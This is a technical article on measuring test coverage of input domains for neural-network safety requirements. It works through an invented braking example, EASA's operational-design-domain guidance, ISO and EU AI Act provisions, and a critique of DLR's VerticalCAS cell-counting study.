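# Test coverage of the input domain for neural-network safety requirements

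## What it means for a safety requirement to hold over an input domain

Test coverage of an input domain is the share of the situations a neural network must handle that its testers have tried. Engineers care about it where a wrong output can hurt someone, such as in a network that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image or one that decides when a car brakes. A safety requirement on such a network normally applies to every input in some range, while a test shows what the network does at one input. Testers therefore need an argument to draw conclusions about the inputs they haven't tried, and testing methods differ mainly in the argument they use.

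For this purpose, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as sensor readings or the pixels of an image, and returns another list of numbers, which the surrounding system uses as a label, a distance or a command. The network computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. Training sets the multipliers inside the network, called weights, by adjusting them until the outputs fit a large set of examples well enough. Much of the difficulty in showing that a network meets a safety requirement arises because nobody writes these weights by hand.

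### Writing the requirement down

The general form is short:

> for every x in D, the pair (x, f(x)) satisfies C

f is the trained network, x is an input and f(x) is the network's output for x. D is the specified domain, the set of inputs over which the requirement must hold. C is the condition, a rule that classifies each pair of input and output as acceptable or unacceptable. C applies to pairs because the right output usually depends on the input. For example, "brake" is the right output five metres from a wall but not on an empty motorway.

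An invented braking network has two inputs, the distance to the nearest obstacle (0 to 100 m) and the visibility (0 to 1,000 m). Its output is "brake" or "don't brake". D is then a rectangle, 100 by 1,000. C is the rule that if the distance is under 20 m, the output must be "brake". (At 20 m or more, the rule accepts either output; a real requirement would also limit needless braking.) Suppose the trained network wrongly outputs "don't brake" whenever the distance is between 10 and 12 m and the visibility is under 50 m. Those inputs form the failure region. A single point in it, such as an obstacle at 11 m with 30 m of visibility, is enough to make the requirement false.

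The failure region measures 2 by 50, so its area is 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1% of the domain. Suppose the testers work only in clear weather, with visibility above 500 m. None of their tests can land in the failure region, however many they run. Adding some fog may not help either. If the foggy tests all use distant obstacles, perhaps because close ones are too risky, the suite can cover every distance and every band of visibility and still miss the combinations that cause failure. If tests were instead spread evenly at random over the whole rectangle, each would have a one in a thousand chance of hitting the region, and the probability of finding the failure would depend on the number of tests.

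Researchers who prove properties of neural networks tend to divide the requirement a little differently, into a precondition that restricts the input and a postcondition that restricts the output. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) both use this division. So does *AutoSpec* (2024), a method for generating requirements from data, where the precondition is a range for each input and the postcondition is a range for the output. Such ranges can express many practical safety properties, and current proof tools handle them efficiently.

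In this form, the braking requirement no longer contains an "if". The precondition is "distance under 20 m, visibility anywhere from 0 to 1,000 m", and the postcondition is "brake". The requirement is the same, but the box now has an area of 20,000, so the same failure region fills 0.5% of it instead of 0.1%. A percentage "of the domain" therefore depends partly on how the requirement is written, and a coverage figure is hard to interpret without its D.

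A fixed range of outputs also cannot express every requirement. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) studied a network that estimates the sideways offset and viewing angle of a simulated camera from its image of an idealised road. The correct answer changes with the camera's position, so no single range of outputs is right for every image. They therefore required each output to be within a tolerance of the true offset and angle for that image, which is again a requirement on the pair (x, f(x)).

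### Input space, domain and distribution

D is easy to specify when the input is two numbers, but harder when it is a camera image. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, give the example of a network that accepts greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, each pixel a whole number from 0 to 255. Every such array is a legal input, and together they make up the input space. Their number has more than 157,000 digits, and nearly all of the arrays look like television static.

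The specified domain is a tiny part of this: the images the camera could produce under the conditions for which engineers designed the system (in aviation and driving, the written list of those conditions is called the operational design domain). Someone has to decide which images belong in it. Ashmore and colleagues include images taken with a fly on the lens, because flies are part of the environment. They put images from a cracked lens in a separate set, for inputs that arise when another part of the system has failed, and they keep images crafted by an attacker apart from both. A team may reasonably leave images from a cracked lens out of D, but it then has to ensure by other means that the network never receives one, or that no harm results if it does.

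Nobody can write D as a list of pixel values. Yang and Rinard instead defined it as every image that the camera model produces from offsets between −40 and 40 units and angles between −60° and 60°, so two numbers determine each 1,024-pixel image. This works because their scene is just a road with a centreline and two side lines under a blank sky. No such formula exists for a real runway or street, and Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers often use machine learning precisely because they cannot fully specify the operating domain.

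Measuring coverage over the raw input space is not useful, because almost all of the cells counted would contain only noise. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) notes that if a tester divides the space of images into small enough cells, only a small share of the cells correspond to physically plausible images, and fewer still to images that can occur in a given application.

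The operational distribution is separate from the input domain and describes how often each input occurs in use. If a fleet at a foggy port uses the braking network, visibility is under 50 m for a tenth of all inputs, and distances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 m whatever the weather, then 0.2% of inputs fall in the failure region. In a desert where one input in a million has such poor visibility, the figure is one in 50 million. The network and domain are the same in both places, and the requirement is false in both. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) account for the operational distribution by dividing the input space into cells, estimating how the network performs in each, and weighting the cells by how often inputs fall in them during use. This yields a probability of misclassification per input.

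The domain is also distinct from the training data, though people confuse the two. Dario and colleagues distinguish the operating conditions, the distribution that the training images came from, and the inputs that the model actually handles acceptably. Engineers usually collect training data to represent the specified conditions, but the match is never guaranteed, and a model can fail on images that resemble its training set and succeed on unfamiliar ones. For example, the braking network could have been trained on many images of fog and still have its flaw. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore requires the rest of the system to ensure that the network receives only inputs that are inside the defined domain and consistent with the distribution considered during development.

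### Why every input, and why a network makes it hard

A safety requirement over an input domain demands correct behaviour at every input, including millions that no car will ever meet. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the classic defence of this demand. Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, which makes 2^54 possible multiplications. Trying them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right, because they could not know in advance which ones it would perform, and because a programmer who writes "the product" does not want to think about particular factors.

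A modern processor doing a billion multiplications a second would finish Dijkstra's exhaustive test in about seven months. A similar speed-up would not make exhaustive testing feasible for images, because even Yang and Rinard's small 32-by-32 greyscale format allows 2^8192 pixel arrays.

Dijkstra's own conclusion was that a tester must stop treating the mechanism as a black box. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs* he described how this helps: one studies the internal structure and argues that if certain cases work, all the others must work as well. An ordinary program makes the argument possible. Suppose an engineer had written the braking rule by hand:

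`if distance < 20: brake`

The tester can see that the line doesn't use visibility, so fog cannot change the decision. Reading the line and running a few tests around 20 m is nearly enough to establish whether the requirement holds. If the programmer had added a special case for fog, it would appear in the code as a branch, and a tool that records which branches the tests run would report it if no test had run it. A written specification also helps, because it usually lists the cases the programmer meant to treat differently.

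A trained network has no line of code for a case such as "10 to 12 m in fog", because its weighted sums combine visibility with distance. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built a testing tool for self-driving networks, observed that branch coverage is of little use here because the network's logic is not expressed as control flow. They also thought it infeasible to write a full specification by hand, since the network imitates a human driver. A partial requirement, such as "brake under 20 m", is still easy to write, but the tester has no list of the cases that the network treats differently. Tian and colleagues instead counted activated neurons (neuron coverage), assuming that inputs with similar activation get similar behaviour. That assumption needs its own evidence.

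The contrast between ordinary programs and neural networks is one of degree. Dijkstra conceded that for ordinary programs the amount of reasoning often becomes excessive, "with the sad result that bugs remain". And a network's weights are fully available for inspection, which makes mathematical proof about some networks possible.

### Judging a single output

A tester also has to know whether an output was acceptable. The rule or person that decides is the test oracle, and Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the test oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. When no automatic oracle exists, a human has to judge. For the two-number braking network the oracle is trivial, because the distance is part of the input. If the input were a camera image, the tester would need the true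 distance from a simulator or a separate measurement. Even then, some labels are debatable. Ashmore and colleagues, for example, ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) adds that many desired properties are hard to specify formally and require expert knowledge of the field. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, describe two partial substitutes for an oracle. One is to run several systems built for the same job and look for disagreements, which misses any error they share. The other, metamorphic testing, changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output and checks whether it does. For the braking network, a tester might require the same decision when only the visibility changes. For an obstacle at 11 m, comparing 30 m of visibility with 500 m exposes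 the flaw, but comparing 30 m with 40 m does not, because the network gives the same wrong answer both times. Both comparisons include an input in the failure region, so a coverage count would treat the region as covered either way.

### Three claims a tester can make

Test results can support different conclusions about a safety requirement. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, by Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, distinguishes falsification, estimation and verification, each of which corresponds to a claim about the requirement.

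One input in D with an unacceptable output is enough to show that a failure exists, and this claim assumes nothing about untested inputs. The claim can still be wrong if the oracle misjudged the output or the input lies outside D. For example, an unacceptable output on an image of static does not refute a requirement about roads. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists the harder task of finding the most likely failure, which requires a model of how probable different conditions are.

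A safety requirement can mean that failures are rarer than some rate. To test this, the tester needs a sample of inputs and has to assume that inputs in use will follow the distribution the sample was drawn from. Sinha and colleagues assume the distribution is known, and acknowledge that every failure then lies inside the modelled domain by definition. A million passed tests in clear weather are good evidence of a low failure rate in similar weather, but they are no evidence about fog unless there is a reason to think the network handles fog the same way.

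The requirement itself is that no failure exists, and showing this takes an argument that covers every untested input. Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". *Toward a theory of test data selection* qualifies this with a theorem that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, provided that the tester can show the test to be reliable. For the braking network, that would mean showing that success at the tested points guarantees success at the others, which is most of the original problem. The alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof over the whole region. Sinha and colleagues note that such proofs need access to the system's internals and a model of it in a formal language, which is a barrier for realistic systems. The proof applies on the road only if the model matches the deployed system and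 D contains the inputs the system will encounter there.

Sinha and colleagues think the rate is usually more useful to know. They argue that on city streets it is trivial to show that some failure exists, and that a yes or no answer gives an engineer little to work with. That seems right, since a tester who has found the failure at 11 m in fog knows that the requirement is false but not how much the failure matters. But a rate applies only to a particular distribution of conditions, and the figure from the desert fleet would badly mislead anyone who moved the same cars to the port. A sound proof would still hold there, because both places lie inside D. A team that can accept rare failures would do better to put a rate, and the conditions it applies to, into the requirement from the start than to require safety on every input and then test only whether failures are rare.

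## What standards and regulators ask testers to cover

Regulators want tests to cover the whole specified domain, but they leave developers to define it and usually to decide how much coverage is enough. The most detailed text comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and aviation equipment in Europe. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (2024) lists objectives for companies seeking approval. Under many of them it gives an "anticipated means of compliance", a method that EASA thinks could satisfy the objective. The paper applies only to systems that assist people or act under their oversight, and only if the network stops learning before approval. It is not law, and EASA can refer to it in a certification project but does not regard it as definitive guidance.

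### How EASA builds the ODD

An applicant starts with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, for which tasks and in which scenarios. The scenarios must include some in which the system does not perform as expected. The applicant also defines the operational domain (OD), the conditions in which the system as a whole must work, such as the weather and the geographical area. Aviation companies already record operating conditions, but EASA considers that practice too informal for systems that learn from data.

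The OD is too coarse for testing a network, so the applicant refines it into an ODD for the component that contains the network. The ODD lists parameters and their ranges, and the applicant traces each parameter to its counterpart in the OD, if there is one. Some parameters are new. For a network that finds runways, the OD might give a minimum visibility, while the ODD would add the camera image's brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Ranges can also depend on each other. If the ODD includes snow only below 5 °C, snow at 5 °C or above lies outside it and should not count as an untested cell.

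The ODD may be narrower than the OD. If the network performs poorly in heavy rain, the applicant can limit the ODD to lighter rain, and EASA suggests that the applicant could stop revising the ODD once the network meets certain performance requirements. This is reasonable if another part of the system takes over in heavy rain, but it also lets an applicant meet a requirement by shrinking its domain. The braking network in the earlier example fails for obstacles at 10 to 12 m when visibility is under 50 m. Retraining might fix that, but the applicant could instead limit the ODD to visibility of at least 50 m. The tests could then cover 100% of the domain without a failure, even if the car still drove into fog.

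EASA expects the ODD parameters to come from industry standards, and wants experts in the system and in the learned component to review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies. The review matters because a coverage count cannot reveal a parameter that nobody listed. EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that fit every range in the ODD but would have been outside it if the ODD had included at least one more parameter. A picture of a flooded runway would be a novelty if the designers never meant the network to handle standing water but forgot to list water as a parameter.

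The ODD then determines what data the applicant needs. The applicant writes requirements for the data's accuracy, origin, labelling, completeness and representativeness, among other things. In safety-related applications, the test data must share no data points with the training data. Ideally the test data are real recordings, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as for flight conditions at or beyond the aircraft's limits.

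### Completeness and representativeness

Under objective DM-08, the applicant confirms that the ODD and the data sets were appropriate. As one means of compliance, EASA anticipates a check of the "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set". The test data set has to be complete and representative enough for its purpose. A data set is complete if it covers the entire ODD to the extent specified in the applicant's own data requirements. It is representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs in the intended application.

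A data set can easily be representative or complete without being both. In the desert fleet from the braking example, one input in a million has visibility under 50 m. A random sample of 100,000 recorded inputs would be representative, but it would probably contain no dense fog. If the testers instead collect equal numbers of inputs for each 50 m band of visibility, the set is complete for that parameter, but 5% of it is dense fog, which is 50,000 times the real share. EASA asks for both properties in the training, validation and test data. Testers can reconcile the two by filling every cell first and then weighting the results by operational use, as Zhao and colleagues do.

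For simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or image brightness, an applicant can check whether a data set is representative by using standard statistical tests that compare two distributions. EASA warns that these tests may be too shallow for images, since nobody can codify every possible background. As an alternative, it describes a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. The applicant would have to show that this probability is high for data that do come from that distribution and low for data that don't. This requires known examples of both kinds, so the applicant still has to know what the right distribution looks like.

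EASA's definition of the ODD includes both the range and the distribution of each parameter, which the braking example treated separately. An applicant who gives only ranges has therefore not fully defined the ODD. If the foggy port and the desert have the same range of visibility but very different amounts of fog, a network approved for one is arguably outside its ODD in the other.

### Each condition, each pair or every combination

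EASA is more specific about combinations when it addresses the network's performance. Before the applicant declares testing complete, EASA expects an evaluation "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", first for the trained network and again for the finished component. This most naturally means 2-way coverage, in which every pair of ranges from two different parameters appears together in at least one test. EASA does not state this explicitly or say how wide the ranges may be. The German Aerospace Center has developed a method for meeting this expectation.

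Suppose the braking network's ODD also includes the road surface, which is dry, wet or icy, and the testers divide distance into 10 bands of 10 m and visibility into 20 bands of 50 m. They can cover each condition at least once with 20 tests, because each test covers one distance band, one visibility band and one road surface. They need 200 tests to cover all pairs of conditions and 600 to cover all combinations of the three.

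With 20 tests, the only one in dense fog might have the obstacle at 80 m and miss the failure. The 200 tests must include one with the distance between 10 and 20 m and the visibility under 50 m. The failure region fills a fifth of that cell, so a random test there has a one in five chance of finding it. If the network failed there only on ice, the 200 tests might never include that case, because one test on a dry road would cover that pair of ranges. The 600 tests would include the icy cell, but the one test there would still miss the failure four times out of five.

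The difference grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five ranges each give 1,125 pairs but almost 9.8 million full combinations. This is probably why EASA asks for pairs, though it doesn't give a reason.

Besides meeting the requirement on pairs, the applicant has to verify that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not change the output too much anywhere in the ODD, including at edge and corner cases. An edge case is rare on one parameter, while a corner case is rare on at least two at once. EASA also wants tests in adverse conditions, some of them outside the ODD. It considers formal methods promising here, though apparently limited so far to local evaluations.

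### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). The comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet issued its responses to the comments. A second proposal, which Unmanned Airspace said would come in 2026, is to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

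On 3 June 2026 the agency also released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and took comments on it until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last issue planned under its current roadmap for AI. The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human may be at a distance or absent, and to other techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Issue 02 remains the finished guidance until a final version of Issue 03 replaces it.

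The industry standard is also unfinished, although EASA is counting on such standards for the ODD parameters. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. They opened the draft for comment on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and at the time aimed to publish it in June 2026. But EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development in its June 2026 annual report. EUROCAE had earlier set a target of June 2027 for a companion document with supporting information.

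The first edition of the standard, when published, will not cover the most critical functions. According to the committee's slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and only at development assurance level C or below. Aviation engineers assign levels from A to E according to how much harm a failure could do, with A and B for components whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Developers of level A or B components can still use EASA's objectives as a guide, but the standard will not give them an agreed method.

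### Road vehicles

For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers the subject in several documents. ISO 34503 (2023) describes how to write the ODD of an automated driving system. It groups conditions in a hierarchy under three headings: scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic. The developer states which of these conditions belong to the ODD. The shared vocabulary makes it easier to compare two ODDs and gives testers a starting list of parameters, but the list does not determine which combinations to test.

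ISO 21448 (2022) addresses hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera misreads a scene in low sun. Developers classify scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They can test the known hazardous scenarios directly and change the design to reduce the risk. They have to search for the unknown hazardous ones, for instance by driving long distances or running randomised simulations, until they have grounds to think the remaining risk is acceptable.

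Counting cells helps mainly with known scenarios, such as a close obstacle in fog once a tester has made a cell for it. If the braking network also failed when low sun hit its sensor, but nobody had listed low sun as a condition, the test suite could cover every cell without testing for that failure. EASA's "novelty" also comes from a condition missing from the list.

Under ISO 21448, developers choose an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate, and derive from it how much testing they need, for example how many kilometres. The standard does not set the criterion. The resulting figure relates to risk in use, not to the share of conditions or combinations that the tests cover.

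ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts this safety work to components that use AI. Its treatment of data is close to EASA's. It requires developers to consider properties such as completeness and representativeness, and likewise leaves them to decide what is sufficient for their system. Testers can use combinatorial methods under any of the three ISO documents, but unlike EASA's guidance, none of them makes coverage of all pairs a general requirement.

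### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires the provider of a high-risk system to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the system's intended purpose. Where the purpose requires it, the data must also reflect the geographical and other circumstances of use. The provider specifies the intended purpose, including the conditions of use, so the party that has to show compliance again defines the input domain.

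The same article requires an examination for biases that could affect health and safety. EASA lists this duty beside its own objectives in slides from November 2025. The duty is relevant to coverage because the Concept Paper defines data as biased if they do not represent the phenomenon under study. A test set with too little fog could be biased in this sense even if no person is treated unfairly.

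Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Neither article specifies whether tests must cover single conditions, pairs or every combination, and neither sets a minimum figure. "Appropriate" can mean a very strict test for a dangerous system, but a tester cannot work out from the word alone how many foggy images to collect.

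An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products such as lifts. Neither date applies directly to aircraft or cars, because the Act relies on the laws for those sectors to take its requirements into account. Article 108 provides for this in aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the part of the Act that contains Articles 10 and 15. Aviation applicants will therefore follow EASA's version of the Act's data duties.

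### How much coverage is enough

EASA describes a way to count coverage. The applicant divides the range of each parameter into intervals, which cuts the domain into multi-dimensional boxes, and counts the data points in each box. EASA sets neither the number of intervals nor a minimum number of points, and the choice of intervals can greatly change the result. With ten parameters, halving every interval multiplies the number of boxes by 1,024, so a suite with one test in each of the original boxes would cover 100% of those boxes but only about 0.1% of the new ones.

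EASA says it leaves this open because reliable information about how the relevant phenomena are distributed over the operational design domain (ODD) is hard to obtain. Each data set therefore needs its own assessment, using several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert work. EASA took this conclusion from MLEAP, a two-year research project carried out for the agency by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

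In the summary of the MLEAP project's final report of May 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identify more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. They tried methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, finding damage on aircraft, and keeping drones from colliding with other aircraft. They rejected few of the methods and found the results for tables and images encouraging, but the speech experiments gave no useful results. No method could isolate even some of the factors, and the results of every method needed expert analysis to interpret.

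These findings support EASA's decision not to prescribe one method or threshold for every system. A 95% coverage requirement would mean little if applicants could choose the size of the boxes. The case for letting applicants choose the threshold after seeing the data is much weaker. EASA gives a similar warning about representativeness, saying that applicants should set the requirements for a technique before choosing one, so that they don't justify a result after the fact.

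In September 2026 EASA suggested that other authorities ask applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. An authority could reasonably go further and require the applicant to fix the parameters, the intervals and the minimum number of tests per box before testing starts, and to report any later change to the ODD together with the failures that prompted it. A reviewer could then see when an applicant had reached full coverage by removing fog from the ODD, although the chosen numbers could still be wrong.

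## Case studies that count coverage over named operating conditions

EASA leaves applicants to choose the parameters, the intervals and the number of tests. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) made these choices for VerticalCAS and published the resulting count in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. VerticalCAS is a collision-avoidance system in which a neural network advises the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They wanted a repeatable procedure for showing that tests cover a whole ODD. They require a test in every combination of intervals, which is stricter than EASA's "all pairs".

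### Counting cells for VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS works from five variables, and Stefani and colleagues used these as the ODD. The "intruder" is the other aircraft.

| Variable | Range | Cells | Width of each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 30 ft |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 200 ft/min |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 200 ft/min |
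| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 1 s |
| Previous advice | nine options | 9 | one option |

This makes 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. The team had 1.97 million rows of simulation data from earlier projects. Even if every row had landed in a different cell, the data would have covered less than 4% of them. Most of the method therefore aims to reduce the number of cells before counting them.

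Engineers start by grouping parameters that describe similar conditions. For example, they might merge the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter, after checking that this doesn't hide a difference that matters for safety. Stefani and colleagues skipped this step because VerticalCAS has few variables.

The next step is to analyze how the remaining parameters depend on each other. Some dependencies follow from physics and can show that a combination is impossible or harmless. Others are only patterns in data, such as fog being more common at dawn, and show that a combination is rare. Stefani and colleagues would let an applicant drop rare combinations only if the certification authority agrees. For VerticalCAS, they used only physical dependencies, which they expressed as two rules.

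One rule removes cells where the altitude gap is too large for a conflict in the time left. The team counts a conflict when the aircraft come within 100 ft of each other vertically at closest approach. With the intruder in level flight, only the pilot's own aircraft can close the gap, at no more than 3,200 ft/min, or about 53 ft per second. With 10 seconds left, it can therefore reach a conflict only if the gap is at most about 633 ft. From about 26 seconds upwards, the rule removes nothing, because the aircraft has time to reach a conflict even from the full 1,500 ft.

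The other rule removes diverging encounters, in which the pilot's own aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing. Stefani and colleagues treat these encounters as non-critical because the gap is growing.

The engineers then divide each range into cells, ideally narrower where a small change matters more. Stefani and colleagues point out that advice is far more useful when the pilot still has time to act on it, which would justify narrower cells at longer times to closest approach. For the demonstration, they used cells of equal width for each variable.

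They also reduced two variables to a single cell each. The intruder flew level in all their scenarios, so they did not divide its vertical rate. They merged the nine options for previous advice because that variable keeps the advice consistent over time and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. This left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells, and the two rules cut the number by a further 60.2%, to 76,416.

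A cell counts as covered if at least one row of data falls inside it, and the method requires every cell that the rules keep to be covered. The 1.97 million rows covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) but only 2,001 of the 76,416 that the rules kept (2.62%). The rules removed more than two-thirds of the covered cells. Each covered cell contained about 300 rows on average, so the size of a data set is a poor indicator of its coverage.

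Nobody had designed the earlier simulations to cover the ODD, so the low figure is unsurprising. The list of the 74,415 missing cells is more useful to an engineer than the figure itself. Stefani and colleagues describe how to turn each missing cell into a new scenario, run it and count again until no gaps remain, but they haven't yet done this.

### Whether the removed cells were harmless

Stefani and colleagues claim that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but this can be true only when the intruder is in level flight. If the intruder is 500 ft above the pilot's aircraft and five seconds from closest approach, the altitude rule removes the case, because at that point it keeps only gaps of up to about 367 ft. But if the intruder is descending at 3,000 ft/min and the pilot is climbing at the same rate, the gap closes by 100 ft every second and the aircraft meet in five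 seconds.

The paper's correction for intruders that also manoeuvre is to add the two aircraft's maximum rates, which raises the limit at five seconds to about 633 ft and brings the cell back. The testers would also have to restore the 32 cells for the intruder's vertical rate, bringing the total back to 6,144,000 before either rule applies. Most of the reduction from 55 million cells comes from narrowing the domain. The 60% reduction that Stefani and colleagues report counts only the cells that the rules remove after that.

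Merging the nine options for previous advice can also hide faults. The network's output can depend on its previous advice, which the system uses to avoid contradicting itself. Suppose the network wrongly reverses its advice, but only after advising a climb. A row of data with any other previous advice would mark the cell as covered, so a suite with 100% coverage could miss the fault.

The rule about diverging encounters is harder to defend because it assumes that the network's own advice won't make the aircraft converge. For example, an aircraft might be 200 ft below a level intruder and descending slowly, with ten seconds to closest approach. If the network wrongly advises a climb and the pilot reaches 1,500 ft/min, the aircraft needs little more than four seconds to come within 100 ft of the intruder. Tests of a collision-avoidance system should check for this kind of mistake, but the rule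 deletes every cell where it could occur.

The two rules are also inconsistent. The altitude rule allows for the pilot's aircraft switching to its maximum vertical rate, whatever it is doing now, while the diverging rule assumes that it keeps its present direction. If the testers applied the altitude rule's assumption throughout, they would keep the diverging encounters that lie within the altitude limit. Half of the cells for the aircraft's own vertical rate lie on each side of zero, so the number of cells to cover would double to 152,832, and the rules would exclude about 20% of the cells instead of 60%. Stefani and colleagues mention testing less critical combinations more sparsely instead of excluding them, which would have been the better choice for diverging encounters.

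A cell counts as covered once a test has exercised it, but the network may still misbehave elsewhere in that cell. The team compares this with a model from ordinary software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a cell corresponds only to running the code. Treating all cells equally can also draw testing effort towards conditions that rarely occur. The team calls the study a proof of concept because they have not yet tried the method on an ODD with many parameters, where grouping and statistical dependencies would matter most.

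### Covering pairs instead of every combination

Covering pairs is the simplest useful case of t-way coverage, in which testers choose a small number t and cover every combination of values for every set of t parameters. The earlier example of ten parameters with five values each has 45 pairs of parameters, each with 25 pairs of values. This makes 1,125 pairs of values to cover, compared with 5^10 = 9,765,625 full combinations.

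The number of tests is smaller still, because each test contains 45 pairs at once. At least 25 tests are needed, because any two parameters have 25 pairs of values and each test contains only one of them. 25 tests are enough for up to six parameters with five values each, so ten parameters need somewhat more. For triples (t = 3), the same arithmetic gives 15,000 combinations and a minimum of 125 tests.

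Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, prove the general result for driving functions. With m parameters of S values each, covering every combination takes at least S^m tests, whereas t-way coverage needs at most (m choose t) × S^t. They note that a realistic list of driving conditions can easily reach 50 parameters. Even if each parameter is only yes or no, covering every combination would take 2^50 tests, about a million billion, while pairwise coverage would need at most 4,900.

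Testing pairs of conditions also means that correcting a badly chosen cell requires fewer new tests. Cheng and Yan treat a cell as a "believed equivalence", meaning that experts expect the network to do equally well on all inputs in it until a test proves them wrong. For example, experts might believe that a network will detect any vehicle ahead on a straight road in sunny weather, but then find that it misses a white one because snow covers the road. The engineers can fix the network, or they can decide that the cell was too coarse and either add snow to the list of conditions or split an existing range. If they split one range in the example with ten parameters, at most 45 pairs lose their test. With full combinations, the same split could leave 1,953,125 cells without a test.

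Covering every pair of conditions can leave combinations of three untested, as with the braking network that fails only on ice. Even in Cheng and Yan's example, which has three parameters of two values each, six tests cover every pair but miss some combinations of all three.

The values of VerticalCAS's five variables form 19,280 pairs. A pairwise suite needs at least 6,000 tests, because the altitude difference and the time to closest approach alone form 6,000 pairs. That is far fewer than 55 million, and the suite would bring climbing and descending intruders back into the tests. But the collision at 500 ft and five seconds depends on four variables at once. One test in the suite would have that gap and that time, and another would have the two aircraft moving towards each other fast, but no test would have to combine these conditions. Pairwise coverage is therefore a reasonable minimum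 for a system whose dangers come from several quantities acting together, but it is not sufficient.

### Dividing the domain into smaller domains

Another way to keep the numbers manageable is to divide the ODD into small domains, called micro-ODDs, and test them one by one. In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) did this in a simulation of a self-driving shunting locomotive at a rail yard in Munich. They chose a single manoeuvre, from one track to another, in sunny weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They split the route into four micro-ODDs, starting a new one wherever the track layout became more complicated.

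The test scenarios used a cube to represent any obstacle the locomotive might meet, instead of listing separate obstacles such as people or animals. The cube's edge ranged from 0 m (no obstacle) to 3 m in half-metre steps. Combining these seven sizes with eight variations of the scenarios gave 56 test runs.

The software handled cubes smaller than 2 m well when they stood on the locomotive's track, but it failed to detect the largest ones, of 2.5 and 3 m. The cause was the default settings of the program that groups the laser scanner's measurements into objects. The tests found this failure because they covered the whole range of sizes. A tester who assumed that the smallest cube was the hardest to detect, and tried only that one, would have missed it. In the tests, the locomotive also stopped for obstacles on neighbouring tracks, because its digital map described 1.5 km of track with only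 27 points and was inaccurate on curves.

The obstacle detector in these tests was a conventional algorithm, so the results support dividing up a range but do not show how neural networks behave. The 56 runs also cover a tiny part of the yard's operation. Adding rain, darkness and the other tracks would require a micro-ODD for each combination, so the number of micro-ODDs would multiply as before. Testing with a cube saves a great deal of work, but the results apply to real obstacles only if the detector treats them like cubes. It may not do so for a thin pole, which returns far fewer reflections to a laser scanner.

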